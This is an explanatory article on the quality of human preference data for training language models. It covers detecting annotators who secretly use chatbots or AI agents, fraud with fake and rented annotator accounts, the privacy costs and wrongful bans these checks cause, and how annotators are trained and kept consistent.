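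To avoid a single set of weights, Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can reflect the preferences of different groups. The tired user could then choose a frank assistant or a gentle one. This would suit questions of tone, but they note that such models could still affect the rest of society, and that someone would have to decide which groups to represent.

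## How do labs detect annotators who use language models to do the work?

Annotators can ask a chatbot which of two responses is better and submit its answer as their own. The reward model then learns the chatbot's preferences while the lab believes it has human ones. Labs that deliberately use AI judges can discount those comparisons because they know which ones came from a model.

Suppose annotators split evenly between a brief answer and a full one, and the chatbot always picks the full one. If 10% of the comparisons come from the chatbot, the full answer wins 55% of the time, for a reward advantage of about 0.2. If the 10% of annotators who use the chatbot also work three times as fast as the others, they supply a quarter of the data, and the advantage rises to about 0.5. The chatbot's choices have this effect because they all favor the same answer, whereas random clicks mostly cancel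 out.

Chatbot use is hard to detect in preference work because annotators choose a response with a click, leaving no text to examine. Gold items catch people who click at random, but a chatbot may well choose the accepted answer. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more often than human annotators did, so undetected chatbot use could raise inter-annotator agreement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model's labels stand out from those of a group of people. The test is meant for projects that want to replace an annotator with a model, but if a model's labels don't stand out, a lab can't expect to detect its use from the labels alone. Requiring a written explanation for each choice gives the lab text to examine, but it also gives annotators another reason to use a chatbot.

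### How common is it?

In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize abstracts of medical papers. They combined typing records with a classifier trained to tell human writing from a language model's, and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33 to 46% of the summaries.

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used Prolific to repeat a task that three of them had run before. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), they estimated that about a third of 168 participants had used a model when given no instructions on whether they could.

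Later studies of Prolific found lower rates, though they used different tasks and measures. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzes keystrokes from 928 participants in three studies in mid-2025. A script flagged people who pasted text or typed too few keys for the length of their answers, and the researchers compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the finished answer. About 9% of participants submitted answers that pointed to AI or other outside help, even though the studies included measures to deter it.

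Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants whose copying and pasting suggested a chatbot, and anyone who admitted using one. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific (four out of 50) and 84% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people. Xu and Malkin had no independent way to confirm who had used a model.

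In 2025, Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood raised the possibility that AI agents could complete entire surveys by themselves. His agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, according to the abstract in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). He concluded that researchers can no longer assume that "a coherent response is a human response".

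Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood showed an agent can complete a survey, but not that it can keep an account on a managed platform for months without being detected. They want researchers to count such agents separately from people who get a model's help with their answers. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction between agents and people who use a model is useful.

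In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tests to AI agents, people on seven platforms, and 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. Of the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was small enough to be due to chance. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study that Prolific funded, estimated the share of agents at 11 to 16% on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less everywhere else.

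| Study | Pool | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* | Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Summaries written with a model's help | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, 2023 | Summaries written with a model's help | 33–35% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | Prolific, 2025 | People whose answers didn't match their typing | About 9% |
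| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | People with suspicious pasting or who admitted use | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, 2025 | People with suspicious pasting or who admitted use | 84% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Prolific, published 2026 | People who failed any of five tests for AI agents | 6% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, published 2026 | People who failed any of five tests for AI agents | 41% |

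### From surveys to preference comparisons

None of these studies measured preference comparisons. The nearest direct evidence is a Mercor spokeswoman's statement, reported by Mint, that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. Mint reported no number.

Annotators probably use language models less for simple comparisons, which require only a click, than for summaries, where a chatbot saves a lot of effort. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts tasks with a lot of text at the highest risk. Only 67% of the people whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using a model answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although the chatbots that the researchers tried all got it right. The suspected users may have let a model write their longer answers and then clicked carelessly through the rest. An annotator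 who did the same in preference work would produce noisy labels, which gold items can catch.

Most of the effort in a difficult comparison goes into reading, so an annotator who has to judge two long answers about tax law and explain the choice has much more to gain from a chatbot. Language model use is therefore probably low for short, everyday comparisons and higher for specialist projects that require explanations, though specialists also have better-paid work to lose.

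### Typing, text and time

Typing records have performed best against AI agents. In Zhang and Walatka's tests, these records flagged every commercial agent that worked alone and none of the 211 people who took the survey in person. When a person worked alongside one of the agents, the detection rate fell to 63%, though a problem with the survey's design may explain part of the drop. Zhang and Walatka caution that their tests may miss people who only use a model to help with their own answers, which is the more likely problem in preference labeling.

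One AI agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, passed every test it attempted. Running it on a survey that paid $1 cost $6.23. Annotation often pays much more than surveys do, so labs can't rely on cost to discourage annotators from using agents.

Copying and pasting is weaker evidence unless the lab looks at what people copied. In Xu and Malkin's study, 31% of participants copied or pasted something at least once. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% did so on a page with an open-ended question. A careful annotator may copy a claim into a search engine to check it.

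Text classifiers need a good sample of human writing to compare against. Veselovsky and colleagues had one, because other workers had summarized the same abstracts before chatbots became common. Their classifier marked 55% of summaries as machine-written when the worker had copied text and 9% when the worker had not. The classifier had no information about copying, so the gap is good evidence that it detected something real. A lab rarely has a similar set of old explanations for its own comparisons, and an explanation may be only a sentence or two long. Xu and Malkin cite research that found automatic detectors unreliable even on longer texts.

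Labs can also have people read the answers for signs of model use. In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers rated how likely each person was to have used a model, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.72. Copying records or the person's own admission supported 80% of their suspicions, but the researchers cleared 11 people whom those checks had flagged. Odd questions also helped. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, compared with one of the other participants, and Alan Turing came up six times.

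Time on task is weak evidence of whether someone used a model. Suspected users took a median of about 10 minutes on the drone survey, compared with about 6 for the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that checks for people who finish too quickly miss most bogus survey respondents, and that trap questions also confuse some real ones. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* describes researchers who suspected bots because of patterns in response times but accepted that those patterns were not enough to show it. However, a 10-second choice between two long answers shows that the annotator didn't read them, which may be reason enough to discard the label.

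### Comparing an annotator's choices with a model's

A lab could also ask a few common models to judge the same comparisons and check how often each annotator's choices match theirs. Suppose honest annotators match a particular model's choice 75% of the time, while someone who relies on a chatbot matches it 90% of the time. If the lab flags anyone who matches on at least 88 of 100 comparisons, it catches about 80% of chatbot users and wrongly flags about one honest annotator in a thousand.

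This check would be less accurate with real annotators because their tastes differ. Models learned many of their preferences from annotators, so some people will naturally agree with a model. Someone who sincerely likes thorough, well-organized answers might match the model 85% of the time and would have about a one in four chance of exceeding the threshold. Removing such people would make the pool less like the model but not necessarily more honest.

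### Platform checks and workplace monitoring

Prolific sells two "authenticity checks", one for free-text answers and one for bots. The bot check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. But 124 people are too few to establish a very low error rate, because a check that wrongly flagged 2.4% of people would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

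Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific has not released the tool to them. Rothschild and colleagues make a similar complaint about Westwood, who withheld his agent's code. Prolific and Westwood each have a reason for secrecy, but readers have to take their results on trust.

Prolific promises customers twice their money back for participants whom the check flags, which suggests that the company has confidence in the check. The promise also means that customers have no financial reason to question a flag.

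Mercor requires contractors to use time-tracking software, which is meant to confirm that they are working during the hours they bill and not using AI to do the job. Insightful, which sells monitoring software to Mercor, says on its website that Mercor's systems collect activity data alongside the finished work and use it for billing, compliance and alerts. Mercor also requires a small percentage of applicants to share their screens during the interview.

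Mercor says it caught some contractors, but its checks' accuracy can't be judged without knowing how many people it missed or wrongly accused. Activity data is also a poor measure of reading, as Upwork warns its clients, and a contractor with a chatbot open may only be looking up a drug interaction.

### Why one flagged annotator in three may be innocent

Even an accurate check can wrongly flag many honest people if most of the pool is honest. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 annotators use a model, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 90 people who use a model and 45 who don't, so a third of the people it flags are honest.

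The share depends heavily on how common model use is:

| Annotators who use a model | Innocent share of those flagged, if the check wrongly flags 5% | Innocent share, if it wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 35% |
| 10% | 33% | 9% |
| 30% | 11% | 3% |

A flag from the same tests can therefore be less reliable on one platform than on another. If Zhang and Walatka's five tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, about four in ten of those flagged on Prolific were wrongly flagged, compared with about one in 28 on Mechanical Turk.

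Repeated checks produce more false flags. A check that wrongly flags 5% of honest annotators each month would flag 46% of them at least once in a year if its mistakes were independent. If its mistakes were correlated, it would keep flagging the same people, such as those who write explanations in a separate editor and paste them in.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the lab does with a flag. If it discards the work of all 135 flagged annotators, the share of model users among the rest falls from 10% to about 1%, and the lab loses only 5% of its honest annotators' work, which is well worth it for the reward model. If it also dismisses all 135 annotators, 45 of them lose their income for something they did not do. A lab can reasonably discard labels on evidence that is much too weak to justify firing anyone.

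A second check reduces the number of people wrongly flagged if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it were equally accurate and applied only to the 135 people already flagged, it would leave 81 who use a model and about two who don't. One example is the manual comparison of keystrokes with finished answers in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research*. A lab could also ask a flagged annotator to talk through a few recent choices on a call, and pay for the disputed work while it investigates.

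Detection mistakes may also affect some annotators more than others. Xu and Malkin's two readers rated the answers of suspected language model users as more polished and detailed. A supervisor who treats polish as a warning sign will tend to suspect good writers, the kind of annotator Anthropic's researchers looked for in 2022.

### Privacy

More evidence about each annotator would reduce wrongful accusations, but collecting it means watching people more closely. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends that keystroke logs record only patterns, such as whether someone typed or pasted, and never sensitive content. It also advises checking whether methods that use IP addresses comply with EU data protection rules. Xu and Malkin recorded what participants typed, but told them beforehand and paid everyone, including those they suspected.

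Screenshots of a contractor's whole computer collect far more than this, including private messages and medical or bank details. Some Mercor contractors have complained of intrusive surveillance, according to Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, and Mercor's breach reportedly exposed screenshots of workers' computers. A lab that records copying and typing only inside its own labeling page would expose much less in a breach, and these records also have the best published evidence behind them.

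### Requests, pledges and declared assistance

Labs can try to reduce model use as well as detect it. In a second experiment, with 720 people on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues tested different instructions and obstacles to copying. Using a classifier, they estimated model use at 28% with no restrictions, 24% when they directly asked people not to use a model, and 16% when they also made copying harder. Asking people to write summaries in their own words made almost no difference.

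Xu and Malkin asked one group on Prolific to agree to complete the survey without AI. Suspected AI use fell from four people in 50 to none, which is too small a change to rule out chance. The request takes almost no effort, so it is worth making anyway.

Stricter measures can damage the data. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Blocking pasting also removes one of the best signs that someone used a model. Even directly asking people not to use a model made summaries worse in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment. Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those by people who had received the request kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's key terms.

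Some labs might do better to allow certain uses of language models as long as annotators declare them. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all model use as cheating. An annotator who uses a chatbot to fix the grammar of an explanation has still chosen the better response themselves, unlike one who asks the chatbot which response is better. A rule that bans both gives the first annotator a reason to hide something harmless. People already tend to hide model use. Of the 31 participants whom Veselovsky and colleagues identified as using a model by their most reliable signs, only 11 admitted it.

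If annotators disclose when they used a language model, the lab can mark those comparisons and test whether the reward model learns something different from them. Even help with one part of the job could change which response an annotator prefers. For example, an annotator who asks a chatbot to check a fact may also see it praise one of the responses.

A lab could measure how much a model's suggestions sway annotators before deciding what help to allow. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five people labeled each of 200 quotes, either without help or with a model's suggestions in one of three formats. The most forceful format highlighted the suggested label in color. A lab could run a similar test on preference comparisons by showing the model's pick to half its annotators and counting how often their choices move toward it. If the choices move a lot, annotators should record a preference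 before they see any help.

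## How do labs detect fake, shared and traded accounts?

Even an annotator who never uses a chatbot may not be the person the vendor tested. A friend may have taken the qualification test for them, or they may have bought the account from someone who passed. Large vendors forbid reselling accounts, but a lab usually sees only an account name beside each comparison, so it relies on the vendor to know who made each choice.

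| Type of fraud | What the lab believes | What is actually happening |
|---|---|---|
| Invented credentials | A cardiologist compared the treatment plans | The annotator has no medical training |
| One person with several accounts | Three people agree | One person answered three times |
| Several people on one account | One annotator's standards keep changing | Relatives or colleagues take turns |
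| Sold or rented account | The person who passed the test does the work | A buyer or hired stand-in does it |
| False location | The annotator lives in Spain | The annotator lives in Kenya |
| Stand-in at the test | The annotator passed | Someone else passed for them |

A single account can involve several of these problems. For example, someone in Nairobi who rents a Spanish account has a false location and relies on another person's test result.

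### What fraud does to preference data

Suppose three annotators compare the two answers about red wine on a wool sweater, and all choose the long one. The lab will probably treat the question as settled, and might even turn it into a gold item. But if one person runs all three accounts, the lab has counted one opinion three times. If users were evenly split between the answers, three different people would all agree only a quarter of the time.

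The effect is larger in small pools. In a project with 30 accounts, one person might run six. If the lab sends each item to three accounts at random, that person casts at least two of the three votes on about 9% of items. The project's agreement rate would barely show this, because only 15 of the 435 possible pairs of accounts belong to the same person. Even if those pairs always agreed, a rate of 73% would rise only to about 74%. In a pool of 1,000 accounts, the same six would cast at least two of the three votes on about one item in 11,000, so a large pool and random assignment protect a lab quite well.

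Many projects pay for only one label per comparison, so one person can't create false agreement by labeling the same comparison from several accounts. But if the 30 accounts each label the same number of comparisons, the reward model still learns a fifth of its preferences from one person.

A skilled person using a rented account may produce good labels, but the lab's records of who made them will still be wrong. A lab that wanted Spanish opinions on Spanish politics would be training on other people's, and any table it published of comparisons by country would be inaccurate.

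### Why accounts are worth buying

Outlier sets pay according to the country where the annotator lives. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, found that some workers in low-income countries exploit this by buying accounts registered in richer ones. Others work on an account whose owner lives in a richer country and split the earnings with the owner.

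One seller offered the reporters an account for $70 and claimed that it paid $35 an hour. When the reporters posed as an account owner, they offered workers 40% of the earnings. At $35 an hour, a worker would get $14 and the owner would get $21 without doing any of the work. Outlier has advertised a top rate of $7.50 an hour for Tagalog work in the Philippines, so a worker there could nearly double their pay under this split.

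Country limits create demand for accounts even where pay is equal, because people in excluded countries cannot earn anything legitimately. Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, closed in Kenya in March 2024, leaving many people there who knew the work. Six of the seven people who answered the reporters' advertisement were in Kenya. AlgorithmWatch suggests that the closure may explain this, though seven replies to one advertisement are weak evidence.

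Comparitech, a technology review site, found hundreds of Upwork accounts for sale at an average asking price of more than $1,300. Most buyers seemed to want to get around Upwork's approval process or regional restrictions. An Upwork account may be worth more because it comes with reviews and a work history, though asking prices don't show what buyers paid.

Bonuses can also encourage sharing. Thomas Le Bonniec of the research group DiPLab, citing interviews with workers, said in a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times that Outlier offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked all 24 hours would have about seven minutes per task, and someone who slept for eight would have less than five. Two people sharing an account would find the target much easier.

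### Documented cases

The best-known case involves Scale's work for Google. In 2025, Inc. magazine reported on internal documents, covering March 2023 to April 2024, about "Bulba Experts", a program that helped train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's summary of the report, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, clients required certain degrees, but a former manager said nobody verified them. Contractors submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot text. Scale often paid them anyway, and some of those it caught disguised their location to get back in. The manager recalled Scale once adding 800 spammers to a single team.

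Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed it had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, since Scale could have paid for bad work and then discarded it. It is unclear how much bad work reached Google.

Later in 2025, Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake accounts for AI training work. It also found that Scale had struggled for years with duplicate accounts and disguised locations, and had barred people in some countries from projects, as quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta, which owns Facebook and part of Scale, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted the company. The vendors said they had safeguards against reselling.

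AlgorithmWatch's reporters also contacted sellers. In a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, a man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account using the identity of a reporter posing as a Spanish resident. He claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID, so they did not learn whether the account would have passed. They also paid $100 for an existing account and received nothing. Many of the accounts on sale may therefore not exist, and the number of advertisements is a poor guide to the amount of fraud in the data.

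Another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Nobody verified this, but if it is true, Outlier's checks can catch large numbers of fraudulent accounts. A spokesperson told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before working, and that Outlier investigates suspicious accounts and closes them where necessary. The spokesperson did not directly say whether Outlier can be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work.

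Impersonation in video interviews is a plausible next step, since vendors now often admit people through a conversation with an AI avatar. There seems to be no published case of it in annotation work, but the Mercor breach of 2026 has made it easier. The stolen data appears to include identity documents as well as face and voice biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, warned that criminals could use the data to imitate the people in it. He has a commercial interest in that warning, but people can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password.

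### What the checks can and cannot show

Checking identity documents confirms that a real person opened the account. These checks work well against invented identities and make it harder for one person to open dozens of accounts. They are much weaker against account renting, because the owner and the documents are both genuine.

A face check during the work is more useful against renting because it checks who is working at that moment. In its complaints about Outlier, noyb alleges that contributors had to repeat these checks, run by the verification company Persona, without explanation. Repeating the check makes sense if Scale is looking for rented accounts, though that would not excuse failing to explain it.

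Food delivery companies in Britain have also used selfie checks to prevent account renting. Biometric Update cites a Facebook page that offered help to people who were struggling to rent an account because of the checks. The companies responded by checking faces more often.

Device and location signals can reveal many accounts on one computer, or an account that moves from Madrid to Nairobi overnight. Outlier collects device and browser details and internet addresses, according to a summary of its privacy policy by DeleteMe, a company that removes personal data from the web. These signals can also flag honest people. Two married annotators may share a laptop, and mobile networks often put many customers behind one internet address.

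A vendor can check credentials by contacting the university or looking up a license. This is fairly easy for doctors and lawyers in countries with public registers, and much harder for someone who claims ten years of experience in marketing. A short interview or trial task tests the skill directly, and the skill is usually what the lab needs.

Repeated skill checks can catch a stand-in who is less skilled than the account owner. On a ten-item test like the one Meta's team used for admission, a stand-in who matches 73% of gold answers fails about 80% of the time. A strong annotator who matches 90% also fails about 26% of the time. If the vendor acts only after two failures in a row, it catches the stand-in 64% of the time and wrongly suspects the strong annotator 7% of the time. These checks can't distinguish the owner from an equally skilled stand-in.

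Comparing answers across accounts is the most direct way to find one person behind several of them. Shared mistakes on gold items are better evidence than shared correct answers, since good annotators should agree on the correct ones. Two honest people who each miss ten of the same 100 gold items at random would share about one mistake on average, so two accounts with the same eight or nine mistakes deserve a closer look. The vendor should first check whether those items were confusing, because many honest people may have misread them in the same way.

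Annotation vendors don't appear to publish error rates for any of these checks. The nearest figures come from companies that verify identities in other industries. Veriff flagged 4.18% of the checks it processed in 2025 as fraudulent, according to BetaNews' *One in 25 digital identity checks flagged as fraudulent*. That figure doesn't include how many flags were correct. If Veriff's system wrongly rejected just 1% of honest people, nearly a quarter of its flags would be mistakes.

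The rate also depends on who is checked. In the EU and UK, it rose from 4.29% to 9.77% in a year. Veriff's head of fraud products attributed the increase partly to new rules that require more organizations to check identities.

### What honest annotators lose

Business Insider found spreadsheets in which Scale had marked some workers as "cheating" and listed contractors it had "mistakenly banned", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

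In *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an annotator in India told AlgorithmWatch about spending roughly 15 hours over three days comparing pairs of model answers on Outlier. The work earned $20 to $30, or at most $2 an hour. Outlier then suspended the account for an alleged policy breach, did not properly answer questions and did not pay. AlgorithmWatch does not establish whether a breach occurred.

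A petition by contractors, *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, alleges that this happened to hundreds of people, with no warning, explanation or appeal. The claims come from people with a grievance, but Scale's rules allow some of what they describe. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that under Scale's screen-monitoring notice of August 2026, automated detections can lead to a suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot.

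Workers on Remotasks in the Philippines made a similar complaint, telling reporters that Scale often deactivated accounts when people tried to resolve payment problems. Scale said payment delays were "exceedingly rare", according to Outsource Accelerator, a trade publication.

Excluding whole countries harms far more honest people. The documents that Inc. obtained called for refusing or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. If a country has 1,000 annotators and 100 of them are cheating, excluding it means 900 honest people lose their work. If 40 of the cheats then return through foreign accounts and no honest people do, every remaining annotator from that country is a cheat. The lab also loses the country's honest judgments, which may already be scarce in its data.

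Identity checks also reduce honest annotators' privacy. Scale can keep verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction. On monitored projects, it captures the screen about once a minute, including other tabs and personal messages, and normally deletes the images after seven days. Contributors can refuse monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on those projects.

Scale says its checks prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and ensure accurate pay. This reasonably justifies some face checks and screenshots, but not the advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook that noyb says it found on Outlier, because those don't help verify who is working. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, notes that no regulator has ruled on the complaints, which Scale disputes.

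It is unclear whether contributors can get a ban reversed. Outlier's statement to AlgorithmWatch mentioned investigations but no appeals. A vendor that withholds pay from everyone it bans saves money even when it bans the wrong person. A lab could remove that incentive by requiring the vendor to pay for accepted work even after closing an account. The lab could also ask how many bans the vendor reversed on appeal, which would give a minimum number of mistaken bans.

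## How are new annotators trained and kept consistent?

Annotators who pass a qualification test can still weigh accuracy, tone and length differently from one another. Labs reduce these differences through calibration. They show new annotators which responses the researchers chose and why, then keep giving everyone some of the same items and discuss disagreements. Calibration should make judgments more consistent, but it is harder to show that it makes them more accurate.

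### OpenAI's onboarding in 2020

The best-documented procedure comes from OpenAI's 2020 project on summarizing Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues tried the task themselves, then wrote instructions that included a table of Reddit slang and a worked example of a comparison.

Even careful instructions left gaps. In a separate task, annotators scored summaries from 1 to 7. A summary could score at most 5 for accuracy if it included anything, however small, that wasn't in the post, and a 7 meant that it had no mistakes. This left it unclear when to give a 6, so the instructions referred confused annotators to a list of answers to common questions.

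For some of the comparisons in their paid training, new annotators immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The reason is probably more useful than the choice. For example, if the researchers rejected a summary because it invented a detail, an annotator who knows this will look for invented details next time. Without the reason, the annotator may conclude that the researchers chose the other summary because it was longer.

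Before reading the post or comparing two summaries, annotators also wrote down what they took each summary to mean. In one single-sentence summary from the paper, the writer expects to cry like a baby and offend her mother-in-law. Someone who has read the post knows that she is nervous about shopping for a wedding dress, and may not notice that the summary leaves this out. Stiennon and colleagues found that this step exposed ambiguities that annotators might otherwise have missed.

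Once the main work began, about 10 to 20% of each person's items came from a pool that other annotators also labeled. The researchers used these items to measure agreement and could show people where they had differed. Someone who labels 1,000 comparisons would share 100 to 200 of them, which gives an agreement rate accurate to within about 6 to 9 points. That is precise enough to identify an annotator with 60% agreement when most have 73%, but not one with 68%. Sharing items also reduces the number of different comparisons the lab collects, by about 14% if 20 people judge each shared item and these items make up 15% of everyone's work.

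Annotators could raise hard cases in the project's chat room, office hours and calls, and the researchers sometimes learned from the annotators too. When annotators scored summaries of news articles, they rated the article's first three sentences well above the reference summaries, which came from highlights on the news sites. To check for a mistake, the researchers examined 143 of these judgments and found 20 in which an annotator had preferred the copied sentences by at least three points. The annotators' explanations made sense, and 13 of the 20 reference summaries left out a key point, while ten included information that wasn't in the article.

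In 2019, OpenAI interpreted annotators' preference for copied sentences as a sign that they were judging the wrong thing. If the 2020 team had trained its annotators out of that preference without checking whether it was justified, it would have taught them to overlook real faults.

### Training in later projects

InstructGPT's annotators had a similar onboarding but judged a much wider range of material. Early on, they marked whether a response was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. Annotators can agree that a response is violent without agreeing on what makes a response harmful, so the new questions probably needed less training.

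*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to summarize novels, with many of the annotators OpenAI had used in 2020. A second annotator often gave detailed feedback on a finished task, and the first could respond. This review takes a second person's time, but it checks the work more closely than an agreement rate does and lets the first annotator explain an unusual choice.

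Wu and colleagues also wrote a rule to address annotators' tendency in the 2020 project to favor longer summaries. Length had explained about a third of the largest model's advantage over a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. In the book project, annotators had to judge how well each summary used its length, such as whether a 200-token summary made better use of 200 tokens than a 100-token summary made of 100. Under this rule, length had no significant effect on ratings. Novels and Reddit posts differ too much for this to be a clean test of the rule, but writing one takes a lab almost no effort.

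A more recent example is PLLuM, a Polish project that started annotation in September 2024. After a pilot round of 100 gold items, Kocoń and colleagues gave each annotator an individual report and held group debriefings about mistakes, unusual cases and the meaning of the guidelines. Annotators had to apply the feedback before starting the main work.

PLLuM's rules also limited how much annotators had to decide for themselves. When ranking four responses, annotators looked first at correctness and helpfulness, and used fluency, safety, fairness, coherence and length to separate responses that were similarly good. When they scored single responses from 1 to 5, the guidelines encouraged them to keep 1 and 5 for clear cases. Two different annotators scored the two responses to each prompt, which kept the scores independent. But if a strict annotator gives one response a 3 and a lenient annotator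 gives the other a 4, the gap may come from the annotators rather than the responses, so the scores are comparable only if everyone uses the scale the same way.

Staff at NASK, a Polish research institute, received extra training in ethical annotation and safety auditing. They handled all the controversial, toxic and adversarial prompts, while outside annotators worked on neutral ones. This spared the outside annotators distressing material and gave difficult cases to people who understood the legal context. It also meant that the preference data on Polish political controversies, where opinions differ most, came from people at one institution with the same training.

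### Labeler drift

Stiennon and colleagues attribute labeler drift, the gradual change in annotators' standards, to new annotators joining the project and existing annotators changing as they do more of the work. Drift could lower annotators' agreement with researchers, or make a model seem better or worse than an earlier one when only the annotators have changed.

To watch for drift, they included the same kind of comparison in most batches. Annotators chose between a summary from the supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, and the Reddit poster's own summary. The researchers tracked how often annotators preferred one source to the other. The quality of the two sources should not change over time, so a steady movement in the rate would suggest that the annotators' preferences were shifting. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

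That result rules out large shifts better than small ones. If each batch included 400 of these comparisons and annotators preferred the baseline 40% of the time, each batch's rate would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so a real rise to 45% could easily go unnoticed. The check also needs a fixed baseline. OpenAI trained several baselines during the project, and switching to a better one would have looked like drift.

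A steady rate can also hide changes that cancel out. Annotators might become stricter about invented details, which hurts the baseline, and more forgiving of omissions, which helps it. Having annotators redo some of their old comparisons would catch this, but the lab has to allow for ordinary inconsistency. An annotator who finds the better summary 84% of the time, with independent mistakes, would reverse 27% of their choices even without drift. The lab could measure that reversal rate by repeating some items after a week, then check whether it is higher after several months.

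When the rate changes, the lab still has to work out whether standards have slipped or training has worked. Comparing annotators' choices with fresh labels from the researchers helps only if the researchers haven't changed their own standards. The InstructGPT team revised its instructions as it better understood what it wanted to measure. Such revisions are usually improvements, but they leave a lab with labels made under different rules. In the summarization project, each new reward model was trained on all the labels collected so far.

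### What discussion does to judgment

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI agreed on about 95% of the summary comparisons they had discussed with each other, compared with 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They don't report how many comparisons they discussed, how hard these were, or whether anyone recorded a choice before the discussion. Discussion plausibly made much of the difference, but the 95% can't be used to measure its effect.

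One of the paper's examples shows how discussion might improve a label. In the post, a vet assistant complains that local fleas have become resistant to the usual treatments and that only a drug called Comfortis still works. One summary wrongly lists Comfortis among the products that fleas resist. An annotator who missed this error would probably change their mind as soon as a colleague pointed to the line in the post.

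The wedding-dress post is different. The summary about the mother-in-law is accurate but misses most of the story. The other summary covers more of it, including trouble with the bridal party, but says the writer has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. Four annotators chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. Discussion can establish that the broader summary contains a mistake, but not how much the mistake matters. OpenAI's instructions generally gave more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to accuracy, but set no firm rule. If all seven annotators had talked until they agreed, the label would have recorded only the view that prevailed.

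Even when there is a right answer, agreement after a discussion reveals little about accuracy. Suppose two annotators each find the better summary with probability $a$, and when they disagree, they talk until one gives way. If the person who is right wins a share $s$ of these arguments, the accuracy of their joint answer is

$$a^2 + 2a(1-a)s$$

If two annotators are equally accurate and make independent errors, agreeing on 65% of comparisons implies that each is right about 77% of the time. After discussion they always agree, no matter who wins the argument. If the right person wins every argument, accuracy rises to 95%. If the right person wins half of them, it stays at 77%. If the right person wins only 30%, as might happen when a junior annotator argues with a confident researcher who is wrong, it falls to about 70%.

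Discussion also makes labels less independent. A majority vote of three annotators improved agreement with OpenAI's researchers because the annotators made some of their mistakes independently. After a group discussion, three votes may be little more than one opinion counted three times. The reward model would also become overconfident about matters of taste. If 77% of people would choose the more popular summary, its reward should be about 1.2 higher than the other's. If discussion raised agreement between pairs of annotators to 95%, about 97% would choose that summary, and the gap would grow to 3.6.

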